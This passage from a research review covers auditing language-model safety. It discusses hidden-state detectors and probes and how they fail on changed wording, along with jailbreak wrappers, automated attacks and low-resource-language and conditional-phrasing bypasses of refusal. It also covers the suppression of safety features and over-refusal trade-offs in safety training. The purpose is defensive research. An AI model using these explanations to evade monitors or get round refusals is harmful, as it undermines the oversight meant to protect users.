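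The same problem affects T3's results on specialised subjects. T3 scored above 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and human resources, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harmful content has a consistent geometric signature. But they compared these prompts with general safe prompts, and a harmless programming question might look just as unusual as a harmful one. Testing whether T3 detects harm or just specialised subject matter would require safe prompts on the same subjects.

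They came closer to this comparison with OR-Bench, a collection of sensitive but harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. After training on 3,500 of these prompts, T3 distinguished similar ones from harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. An auditor can therefore reduce false alarms by including such prompts in the reference set, but someone has to think of them. For example, a detector trained only on English will treat a harmless Welsh question about the bookshop's opening hours as unfamiliar.

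False alarms matter most when missed requests are rare. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 missed harmful requests, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of everything else. It flags 80 missed requests and 495 other prompts, so only about 14% of the flagged prompts are missed harmful requests.

| Missed requests in the pool | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Missed requests flagged | Other prompts flagged | Precision |
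|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 | 41.5% | 5% | 41.5 | 495 | 8% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 499.5 | 2% |

The third row uses T3's result on HarmBench, assuming its error rate measures missed harmful prompts. Even the performance in the first row would be useful, since reading 575 prompts is much less work than reading 10,000, and missed requests are 14 times as common among the 575. The 20 requests that the detector overlooks are a more serious concern. The auditor would probably still see examples of every type if those 20 were random, but would see none of an ordinary-looking type if the 20 included every request of that type.

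The auditor could run the model on the flagged prompts and discard those it refuses. The rest could include both harmless prompts and harmful ones the model answers, so the auditor needs a separate way to judge harm.

### Harm or surface wording?

A common way to judge harm from hidden states is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% for its probes on three benchmarks. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The probes used only the final layer of one model, and the study left resistance to attacks for future work.

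For an auditor looking for unknown request types, accuracy on new kinds of prompt matters more than accuracy on familiar ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on both. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from their training datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, and was close to zero for some combinations of training and test data.

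An accuracy near zero is much worse than guessing between two classes, which suggests that the probe had learned a cue that predicted the wrong class in the new data. Suppose a probe for the bookshop was trained on questions about murderers, all of which the assistant should refuse, and questions about opening hours, all of which it should answer. The probe could classify these questions perfectly by detecting the subject of murder. It would then wrongly flag a customer who asked for a good book about a murder and wrongly pass one who asked how a spy novel ends. *False Sense of Security* likewise attributes the failures to superficial patterns.

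*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports better results for plainly worded requests. It tested probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token in three models. Although the probes were trained on one collection of harmful prompts, they also detected 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench. But they missed a substantial fraction of the requests from the original collection when the researchers put those requests inside jailbreak templates. The requests were the same, so the templates must have caused the failures. The probes also flagged some harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have produced more of these false alarms.

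The two studies differ on how well probes transfer between datasets, but both found large failures when the form of the prompts changed. An auditor can check for this by grouping the labelled harmful prompts by type, leaving one type out of training at a time, and testing the probe on that type. A random split would put every type in both the training and test sets, which would overstate how well the probe handles new types. The same test would work for Latent Guard, which also relies on labelled prompts.

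Some researchers train detectors directly on jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the internal vectors of jailbreaks and harmless prompts in eight models, including three without instruction tuning. They compressed the vectors at each layer into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier on them. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model, starting in the early layers.

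A difference in wording could explain that pattern at least as well as a difference in safety. Even a model that has never learned to refuse represents a long role-play prompt differently from an ordinary question. Most of the jailbreaks were long role-play prompts, and the training and test jailbreaks came from the same wider collection. Kadali and Papalexakis didn't test attacks generated by automatic optimisation.

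The researchers also used the classifier as a defence. When it estimated a more than 70% probability that a layer contained a jailbreak, the model skipped that layer. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the method. Skipping layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Garbled replies counted as successful defences, so the model didn't necessarily refuse. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked assigned the model a persona or role, even though the classifier had been trained on such prompts.

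Other detectors combine labelled examples with a novelty score. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, then applies the Mahalanobis distance to those measurements. This method requires known harmful and harmless prompts but no examples of jailbreaks. Attackers who know how a detector uses hidden states can adapt their prompts to defeat it.

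### Scoring a model without generating text

An auditor might hope to avoid generating and judging answers altogether. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to score a model's safety from its hidden states alone. They fed the model prerecorded conversations and saved its hidden states just before each reply. These states trace a path as the conversation proceeds.

They first fitted an average and a covariance matrix to harmless conversations, keeping only the main directions of variation. If $\hat{h}$ is the closest match to a hidden state $h$ within those directions, the remainder $h - \hat{h}$ points away from the harmless region. They then measured the angle between this remainder and the next step of the path. An angle below 90 degrees means the conversation is moving further from ordinary behaviour.

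The score compares how these angles are distributed in harmless conversations, jailbreak conversations, copies of the jailbreaks in which every reply is a standard refusal, and conversations that simply repeat the harmful request. A model scores well if its jailbreak paths differ clearly from its harmless paths and stay at a steady distance from its refusal paths to the end.

Lin and colleagues compared the hidden-state results with those from 21 kinds of red-teaming test on more than 40 models. The two rankings agreed closely within model families, and the hidden-state method used less than 1% of the tokens and running time. There were large exceptions across families. One model had some of the lowest hidden-state scores in the published results but a red-teaming score of about 80 out of 100, among the highest. The hidden-state ranking also changed somewhat with the choice of jailbreak conversations.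 The average rank correlation between pairs of attack datasets was 0.715, where 1 means the same order.

The method may be more useful for following a single model through training. When Lin and colleagues trained models to prefer harmful answers, the hidden-state measure changed before the models' visible behaviour did in about 76% of runs. A developer could treat such a change as an early warning.

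The score can't replace the answers in a search for missed request types, though, because it describes a whole model and comes from jailbreaks the researchers already had. A bookshop assistant could get the same score with or without its weakness in Welsh if none of the recorded conversations were in Welsh. Someone could calculate a separate score for each cluster, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and a cluster with a few dozen prompts might give a very noisy score.

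### Testing what a prompt does

A check on the model's behaviour doesn't need to judge whether a prompt looks familiar. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents one for jailbreaks that work as wrappers, which are text a person can put around almost any harmful request. Neither this check nor the trained detector the paper compares it with measures distances between hidden states.

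Researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 wrappers on a public website, which the researchers sampled for each day according to user votes. They then fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks from their text. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as new wrappers became popular. The exact figures depend on how well the votes reflect real use, but they show that a detector can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it.

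Retraining the detector every week, even on labels it had supplied itself, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from 4.2% to about 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the wrappers changed gradually. If a completely new kind of jailbreak appeared, the detector would probably label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

The behavioural check, called *active monitoring*, looks for such cases:

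1. A moderation tool selects prompts to which the model gave a harmful response.
2. A language model separates the suspected wrapper from the request inside it.
3. The system puts ten known harmful requests into the wrapper, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a model that normally refuses them.
4. If the responses contain at least five different categories of harm, the system counts the wrapper as a jailbreak.

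A long prompt may lead the model to ignore the substituted request and answer the original one every time. All ten responses would then be harmful, but they would contain only one category of harm. Counting categories prevents these responses from being mistaken for answers to the substituted requests.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output and 18.5% of all attempts, including failed ones. The regularly retrained detector missed 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison changed when Piet and colleagues tried two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the dataset. The table counts only attacks that produced harmful output.

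| New attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (readable text) | 51% | 10% |
| GCG (strings of characters) | 79% | 14% |

Active monitoring still missed a large share of both, mainly because the language model had trouble separating the wrapper from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense. The results still support using active monitoring together with the trained detector, because on the original data it caught three-quarters of the jailbreaks that the detector had missed and that produced harmful output.

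An auditor could use the same substitution to test a cluster. If its prompts share a format, the auditor can put known harmful requests into that format and count how many the model now answers. If they share a language, the auditor can translate requests that the model refuses in English. Substitution doesn't work for a request type defined by its subject, because replacing the request would also remove the subject, so the auditor has to write new requests on that subject and judge the answers directly.

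## Finding out why a cluster is answered: low-resource languages as the test case

An auditor may confirm that a model answers the harmful requests in a cluster and still not know why. The model may fail to detect that the requests are harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. In the bookshop example, the assistant might not recognise a Welsh question about the murderer as a request for the ending, or it might recognise it and still name the murderer. Both failures produce the same reply, but they probably need different fixes.

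Low-resource languages, which have little training text, are a good test case because researchers have measured gaps in both the safety data and the models' refusals.

### Where the language gap remains

Even leading models once behaved very differently in low-resource and high-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a 79% success rate against GPT-4 for harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at a rate within 1% of the rate in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese.

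Small open models still have a large gap. Outside researchers can read these models' hidden states, so most of the evidence about causes comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### What the safety datasets contain

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 21 public resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages. They assessed each language's part of a dataset separately, because a dataset advertised as multilingual may contain very little in one of its languages. The table shows their findings for six categories of harm. "Native" means people wrote or collected the items in that language.

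| Harm category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

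Neither Hausa nor Swahili has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data at all. People often discuss these subjects indirectly, so prompts translated from English may not include the expressions that speakers of the two languages use.

Onuoha and colleagues point out that a shortage of resources doesn't explain the whole pattern. Swahili has native data on political misinformation because researchers collected it around an election, while French has none. Swahili and French each have native data in four categories, compared with two for Hausa. Annotators agreed least in Swahili, where one dataset scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. Even in French, one large native collection uses an automated toxicity score instead of human labels for harm.

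The number of examples can also be misleading. Four Swahili datasets, including one with a reported 101,014 items, draw on the same pool of tweets. A Hausa benchmark is described as having 986 prompts, but only 300 have been released. Translation quality can vary even within one project. One project used the same process for Swahili and Hausa, but its policy documents scored 93 in Swahili and 66 in Hausa, below the project's threshold of 70. The project's Hausa conversations scored 93.

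The audit covers only public resources, many of them test sets or labelled tweets rather than examples of refusals, so it can't show that any particular model has a coverage gap. Onuoha and colleagues note that both African languages lack native multi-turn conversation data. They connect this to a 2026 retest by Marx and Dunaiski, in which single translated prompts rarely worked any more, but longer conversations still produced harmful responses 42% to 71% of the time. The longer attacks worked about as well in English, so the missing African-language data is unlikely to be the main reason they succeed.

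### Harmful requests that still look harmful inside the model

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages to find out whether models register harm in low-resource languages. It classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, with high-resource languages above 1% each and low-resource ones below 0.1%. The test set for each language had 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions, translated from English with Google Translate. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

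| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| 7 medium-resource | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

Some languages did not follow the average pattern. Llama refused only 57% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, while Gemma refused 86% in Swahili, a low-resource one.

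Next, the researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from the final token's hidden state across the ten high-resource languages. Erasing this direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction influences refusal as well as separating harmful from harmless prompts.

They then scored the low-resource prompts along the same direction. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the model refused few of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

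A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still answer both. Suppose it refuses any prompt that scores above 6.

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Amharic | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |

A threshold of 2 would be right for Amharic but would make the model refuse a harmless English prompt. On this account, the model needs a different threshold for each language but doesn't have to relearn what harm is.

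The steering tests were consistent with this explanation. Adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. However, adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues showed in English. The restored refusals therefore show only that the direction can still trigger refusal in these languages. The evidence that the model had recognised the harm comes from the AUROC.

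### Correcting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues built a classifier to make this correction while the model runs. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and describe each prompt by its position in the ten-dimensional space they span.
2. Train a logistic regression on these positions, using the high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
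3. Choose a threshold for calling a prompt harmful.
4. If a new prompt is above the threshold, add the pooled harmfulness direction to its hidden state. Otherwise, erase that direction.

They measured success by *selectivity*, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The table shows averages over three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods that the researchers adapted to use the same examples.

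| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Classifier, high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Classifier with 32 target-language examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST did no better than leaving the models alone, so the practical gain from the classifier is about 20 points over the unmodified models. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama, whose selectivity rose from 26.6 to 41.5 with them but fell to 19.0 without them. A wrong threshold can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, because the method erases the harmfulness direction from any harmful prompt it misclassifies. With only high-resource examples, Llama's refusals of harmful requests in Khmer fell from 44.8% to 25.3%.

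Aziz and colleagues also report that steering preserved the models' general abilities, based on a multiple-choice test in four of the languages. But accuracy was only 23% to 35% both before and after steering, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so the test could detect little loss of ability.

Even the best version left about a third of the harmful requests unrefused. In Gemma, the classifier labelled 94% of these harmless, so a better classifier could help. In Qwen, it correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts, but the model still didn't refuse most of these (52.1% of all harmful prompts).

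Some of these replies may not have been useful. The judge counted garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse, and other researchers have found that Qwen often produces corrupted text in Amharic. Failing to understand a request or write a coherent reply is a different problem from giving competent help with a harmful request.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Aziz and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a general collection of instructions, so the direction may have separated harmless prompts from harmful ones partly by surface wording, as some probes do.

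In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on English prompts and tested it in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless instructions and then with XSTest. XSTest is a benchmark in which harmless prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
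|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop was 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, the probe's results on the look-alikes were little better than guessing. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed nearly the same pattern.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones, and the best layer moved from 13 to 23. The paper also describes both halves of XSTest as safe prompts, although the benchmark pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones. Translation may also have lost harmless meanings, such as that of "kill" in computing. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal scores, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208,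 0.039 and 0.019 respectively. Generally poor translation is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a score based on matching characters could miss a few mistranslated words that change whether a request is harmful.

Another possible cause is how the model splits words into tokens. Telugu needed about eight tokens for each English word, and languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger falls. But Hindi needed slightly more tokens than Amharic in Qwen and had a much smaller fall. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

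*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) matched its harmless prompts to the harmful ones in length and sentence structure. It trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages, so the test doesn't depend on whether an English direction transfers to other languages. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 in three of the four resource tiers, including the one with Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers, which suggests the model had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

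Harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní had silhouette scores around zero or below, even in a space the researchers had built to capture harmfulness. An auditor clustering the hidden states would probably find the two mixed in one cluster.

A model can have different problems with the same language in different scripts. Aya answered 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean and 98% in Korean written in Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the loss of the harm representation itself. An auditor who gives all Korean prompts the same diagnosis could miss this cause.

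### Little of the English refusal signal

Two other studies appear to contradict Aziz and colleagues more directly. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three instruction-tuned models. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions, then wrote versions that sounded more natural in their own communities.

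The researchers computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction in each language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{\text{en}}$ is the English direction and $r_\ell$ is the direction in language $\ell$, neither scaled to length 1. If $r_{\text{en}}$ is (10, 0) and $r_\ell$ is (1, 8), then $r_\ell$ retains 10% of $r_{\text{en}}$, because its component along $r_{\text{en}}$ is 1 rather than 10. The measured values were below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where they were about 27%. Several were negative, including those for Amharic in both Llama and Qwen on the translated questions.

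Oppong and colleagues conclude that harmful requests in these languages don't reach the model's English safety mechanism. Their evidence about behaviour is weaker. They calculated the probability that a model would begin its response with one of several standard refusals, which misses refusals worded differently. This probability averaged only about 1%, but it was highest for Hausa, at nearly 4%, even though Hausa's directions were generally among the least similar to the English ones.

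*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) proposes a similar explanation, called the *refusal-centroid-drift* hypothesis. The hypothesis is that safety training ties a model's internal representation of refusal to English text, and that text in low-resource languages lies too far away to trigger it. Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

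Faruna measured only refusal rates, so these figures can't confirm a hypothesis about hidden states. Faruna defines drift as $1 - R_\ell / R_{\text{en}}$, where $R$ is the refusal rate. This formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between the English and Igala refusal rates. The English requests were direct, while the others had cultural framings such as folklore or historical drama, so the effect of language is mixed with the effect of framing. The software recognised refusals mainly by English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as an answer.

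### Do the findings conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose the English harmful and harmless averages are 10 units apart along the English direction, and the Swahili averages are only 1 unit apart. Swahili then retains 10% of the English signal. If the scores in each Swahili group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is still about 0.92. A weak signal can separate prompts well when scores vary little within each group, so a low retained share and a high AUROC can both be correct.

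That can't explain the negative values. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally put the AUROC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found an AUROC well above 0.5 for Amharic in both Qwen and Llama, the same models that Oppong and colleagues tested. The two studies used almost the same layers for Qwen, so a difference in layer is unlikely to be the reason for the disagreement in that model.

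The choice of prompts is a better explanation, because the two designs probably bias the results in opposite directions. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language. Any difference in style between the harmful and harmless English prompts could carry over into the translations and make the harmfulness direction appear to transfer better than it does. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from unrelated datasets that differed between languages. The English direction could therefore contain one difference in style and the Amharic direction another, making the two look less alike even if the model represented harm the same way in both languages.

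| Study | Harmless prompts | Measure | Result in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Translations of ordinary instructions | AUROC along a shared direction | Mostly above 0.85 |
| Balani and Panda | Translations of look-alikes | AUROC of an English probe | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Matched to each harmful prompt | AUROC of a probe for each language | High for Swahili, near chance for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers |
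| Oppong and colleagues | Different datasets for different languages | Share of the English direction retained | Below 10%, except Swahili in Llama |
| Faruna | None | Refusal rate | 35% to 55%, compared with 90% in English |

The results support different diagnoses for different languages. In Swahili, the models seem to represent much of the harm but often fail to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, and probably Amharic, their representation of harm is weak, at least when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The title of Aziz and colleagues' study is therefore too broad, though they acknowledge in the text that some cases may need better representations. Settling the question would require measuring AUROC and testing steering on the same models, using matched harmful and harmless prompts written by native speakers.

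### Requests that aren't phrased as commands

A model can also fail to refuse because of a request's grammar, even in English. A customer might ask the bookshop's assistant for the same thing with an imperative, "Name the murderer", or with a conditional question, "If someone wanted to know who the murderer was, what would they find out?"

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 models. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten attempts produced a harmful answer. The conditional form was the most successful in every model, with success rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands. The past-tense weakness that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found is one case of this wider weakness to changes in grammatical form.

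The models seemed to detect harm about equally well in every grammatical form. A probe trained only on commands was about 70% accurate on both commands and the other forms. Changing the grammar therefore didn't make recognition much worse, but 70% is a modest score when guessing would give 50%, so it doesn't show that recognition was good.

The researchers then searched Gemma-2 2B for features that affect refusal and found an SAE feature in layer 5 that responds to imperative verbs. When they increased it, the model refused every harmful non-imperative request it had previously answered, compared with 18% when they increased random features. Increasing the imperative feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the sensitive but harmless requests. Reducing it made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of the commands it had refused. Refusal therefore seems to depend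 partly on imperative wording and partly on harmful meaning.

A likely reason lies in the training data. Among the user prompts in Olmo 3's post-training data that end in a command or a question, 81% to 87% end in a command, depending on the stage. Klerings and colleagues tested this cause by fine-tuning a base version of Llama-3.1-8B on safety examples phrased only as commands. No attacks phrased as commands succeeded against the resulting model, but attacks phrased as conditionals succeeded 85% of the time, close to the 90% for a model trained without safety examples. Refusal did generalize to attacks phrased as statements, whose success rate fell from 27% to 5% even though the safety examples contained no statements.

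This is similar to the artificial-language experiment, but it uses a real model with a known gap. The diagnosis was right, since replacing the safety examples with a mixture of forms reduced the success rate of conditional attacks to 8%. However, the same change raised the success rate of attacks phrased as commands from 0% to 23%.

### Safety features that other features hold down

The features that normally lead to refusal are sometimes inactive. This may be because nothing in the prompt activates them, or because other active features push them below their thresholds. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, call features in the second case suppressed.

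Suppose a feature needs an input above 3 to activate. A harmful request contributes 8, so the feature is active. If someone presents the same request as fiction, features related to stories might subtract 6, which lowers the input to 2. The feature is then inactive, just as it would be for a question about the weather. A method based only on active features can't distinguish a feature that was suppressed from one that was never triggered.

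Swain and Dutta rank features with a score called *counterfactual activation potential*:

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \mathrm{SC}(f)$$

$z_\alpha$ measures how strongly refused prompts push feature $f$ towards activation, and $z_\gamma$ measures how strongly other features suppress it. Both are standardised, so zero is average. $\mathrm{SC}$ is the share of refusals that become harmful answers when the researchers switch the feature off. They intended the score to be high only when all three are high, but two negative numbers also have a positive product. A feature with below-average input and suppression can therefore get a high score, so an auditor should look at the three parts separately. The researchers also calculate $z_\alpha$ from the hidden state after other features have subtracted from it, so in the example they would start from 2 instead of 8.

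The experiments are more convincing than the score. In five models, switching off a single feature turned up to 82.5% of the tested refusals into harmful answers. The researchers then had another language model rewrite refused requests until three of the models answered. Of the 30 features they examined, ten per model, 20 became less active, and suppression rose for 19 of those. In a separate test, they left the prompts unchanged and multiplied the suppressing features by eight. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals disappeared. Multiplying random features instead reduced activation by 6% and eliminated 5% of refusals.

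When Swain and Dutta restored one safety feature or weakened its suppressors, the model usually still answered. Refusal seems to depend on several features together, so restoring one is usually not enough, even though losing one can prevent refusal.

Suppression makes it less clear to an auditor whether a model failed to detect harm or failed to act on it, because one part of the model may respond to the harmful content while another cancels that response. These experiments used jailbreaks, and nobody seems to have tested whether suppression also explains why models answer plain requests that the safety data missed. An auditor could compare a cluster's prompts with refused versions of the same requests and check which safety features are less active on the answered ones.

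### From diagnosis to remedy

The auditor should first check whether the model understands the requests, for instance by asking it to translate or summarise them. The auditor can then train a probe to separate harmful prompts from similar-looking harmless ones in the cluster's own language or format. If the probe succeeds, the auditor can compare its scores on the cluster's requests with its scores on refused requests, and test whether steering restores refusal. Varying the grammar and framing of the requests also helps.

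Each cluster needs its own diagnosis, even within one model. After Aziz and colleagues corrected Qwen's threshold, 89% of its remaining failures in Burmese were classifier errors, compared with 29% in Swahili. The table pairs each diagnosis with the remedy the evidence best supports, though researchers have tested only some of them directly.

| What the auditor finds | Likely diagnosis | Remedy to try first |
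|---|---|---|
| Replies are garbled or irrelevant, even to harmless requests | The model doesn't understand the request type | Retest when the model's ability improves, since it may then start giving harmful answers |
| A probe can't separate harmful requests from look-alike harmless ones | The model represents the harm weakly or not at all | Improve the representation through training in that language or format. A new threshold won't be enough |
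| A probe separates them, but harmful requests score lower than refused ones | The model registers the harm too weakly to trigger refusal | Calibrate a classifier with a few dozen examples and use it to steer the model |
| The classifier recognises the harm, but steering doesn't restore refusal | The link between recognition and refusal fails | Train the model to refuse these requests, and block them with a separate filter in the meantime |
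| The model refuses commands but answers the same request in another grammatical form | Refusal depends partly on wording | Add safety examples in varied forms while keeping enough commands |
| Safety features are active for a plain request but suppressed in the cluster's version | Framing cancels part of the refusal signal | Train on framed requests, since restoring a single feature rarely works |

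## Adding training data for a gap and checking that it has closed

To close a gap with more training, a team has to write the missing examples and then check whether they worked. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team looked for safety-related SAE features that existing data failed to activate, wrote examples to activate them, and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting data. If retraining isn't possible, a team can still correct the refusal threshold while the model runs, as Aziz and colleagues did.

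### From missing features to new examples

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a seed set of safety examples from WildJailbreak through the model and record which SAE features they activate. The SAE has about 65,000 features and reads layer 30 of 36.
2. Have a language model score each feature's description for its relevance to safety training. The relevant features that no seed example activates are the main targets.
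3. Write a direct prompt from each target's description, then rewrite it in adversarial styles that keep the same intent.
4. Label each prompt as harmful or harmless, and attach a refusal or a helpful answer to match.
5. Run each prompt through the model and keep it only if it activates the target feature.

The last step is needed because a prompt can match a feature's description without activating the feature. Li and colleagues use a similar loop of finding, writing and filtering, but they also show the writer one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.

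The Qwen Team assume that the model learned the relevant concepts in pre-training but never learned to act on them. This assumption fits requests that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway, as seems to happen with many requests in Swahili. It fits less well when the model hardly represents the harm, because the SAE may then have no feature to target.

The new examples activated 99.74% of the target features. The same number of random safety-related examples left a substantial share of the targets inactive, and adding more ordinary examples raised coverage only slowly. But the filter in step 5 uses the same criterion as the coverage score, so high coverage was almost guaranteed once the writer could produce at least one acceptable prompt per feature. About one target in 385 never got one. As the Qwen Team acknowledge, high coverage doesn't show that the model behaves better.

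### Where the six points came from

The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on 50,000 general instructions plus different sets of safety examples, balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested each version on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

| Safety examples added | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
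| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 ordinary + 4,000 targeted | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |
| 40,000 ordinary | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |
| 200,000 ordinary | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 |

In every row, accuracy equals 100 minus the average of the two error rates. Replacing half of the 8,000 ordinary examples with targeted ones raised accuracy by 6 points. Over-refusal fell by 14 points, which added 7 points to accuracy, and successful attacks rose by 2 points, which subtracted 1. The whole gain therefore came from refusing fewer harmless prompts, and higher coverage did not make the model refuse more attacks.

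The rise in successful attacks may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with a test of 200 prompts of each kind. At that size, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is a little over 4 points. The 2-point rise is less than half a standard error, while the 14-point fall is more than three.

The random synthetic examples raised accuracy by only 0.25, so the improvement didn't come simply from using synthetic text. The model trained on the targeted mixture, with 8,000 safety examples, had almost the same error rates as the one trained with 200,000 ordinary safety examples. This result is useful to developers whose models refuse too much. The model trained with 40,000 ordinary examples stopped the most attacks, but it also refused 43% of harmless prompts and was less accurate than the model trained with the 8,000 targeted examples.

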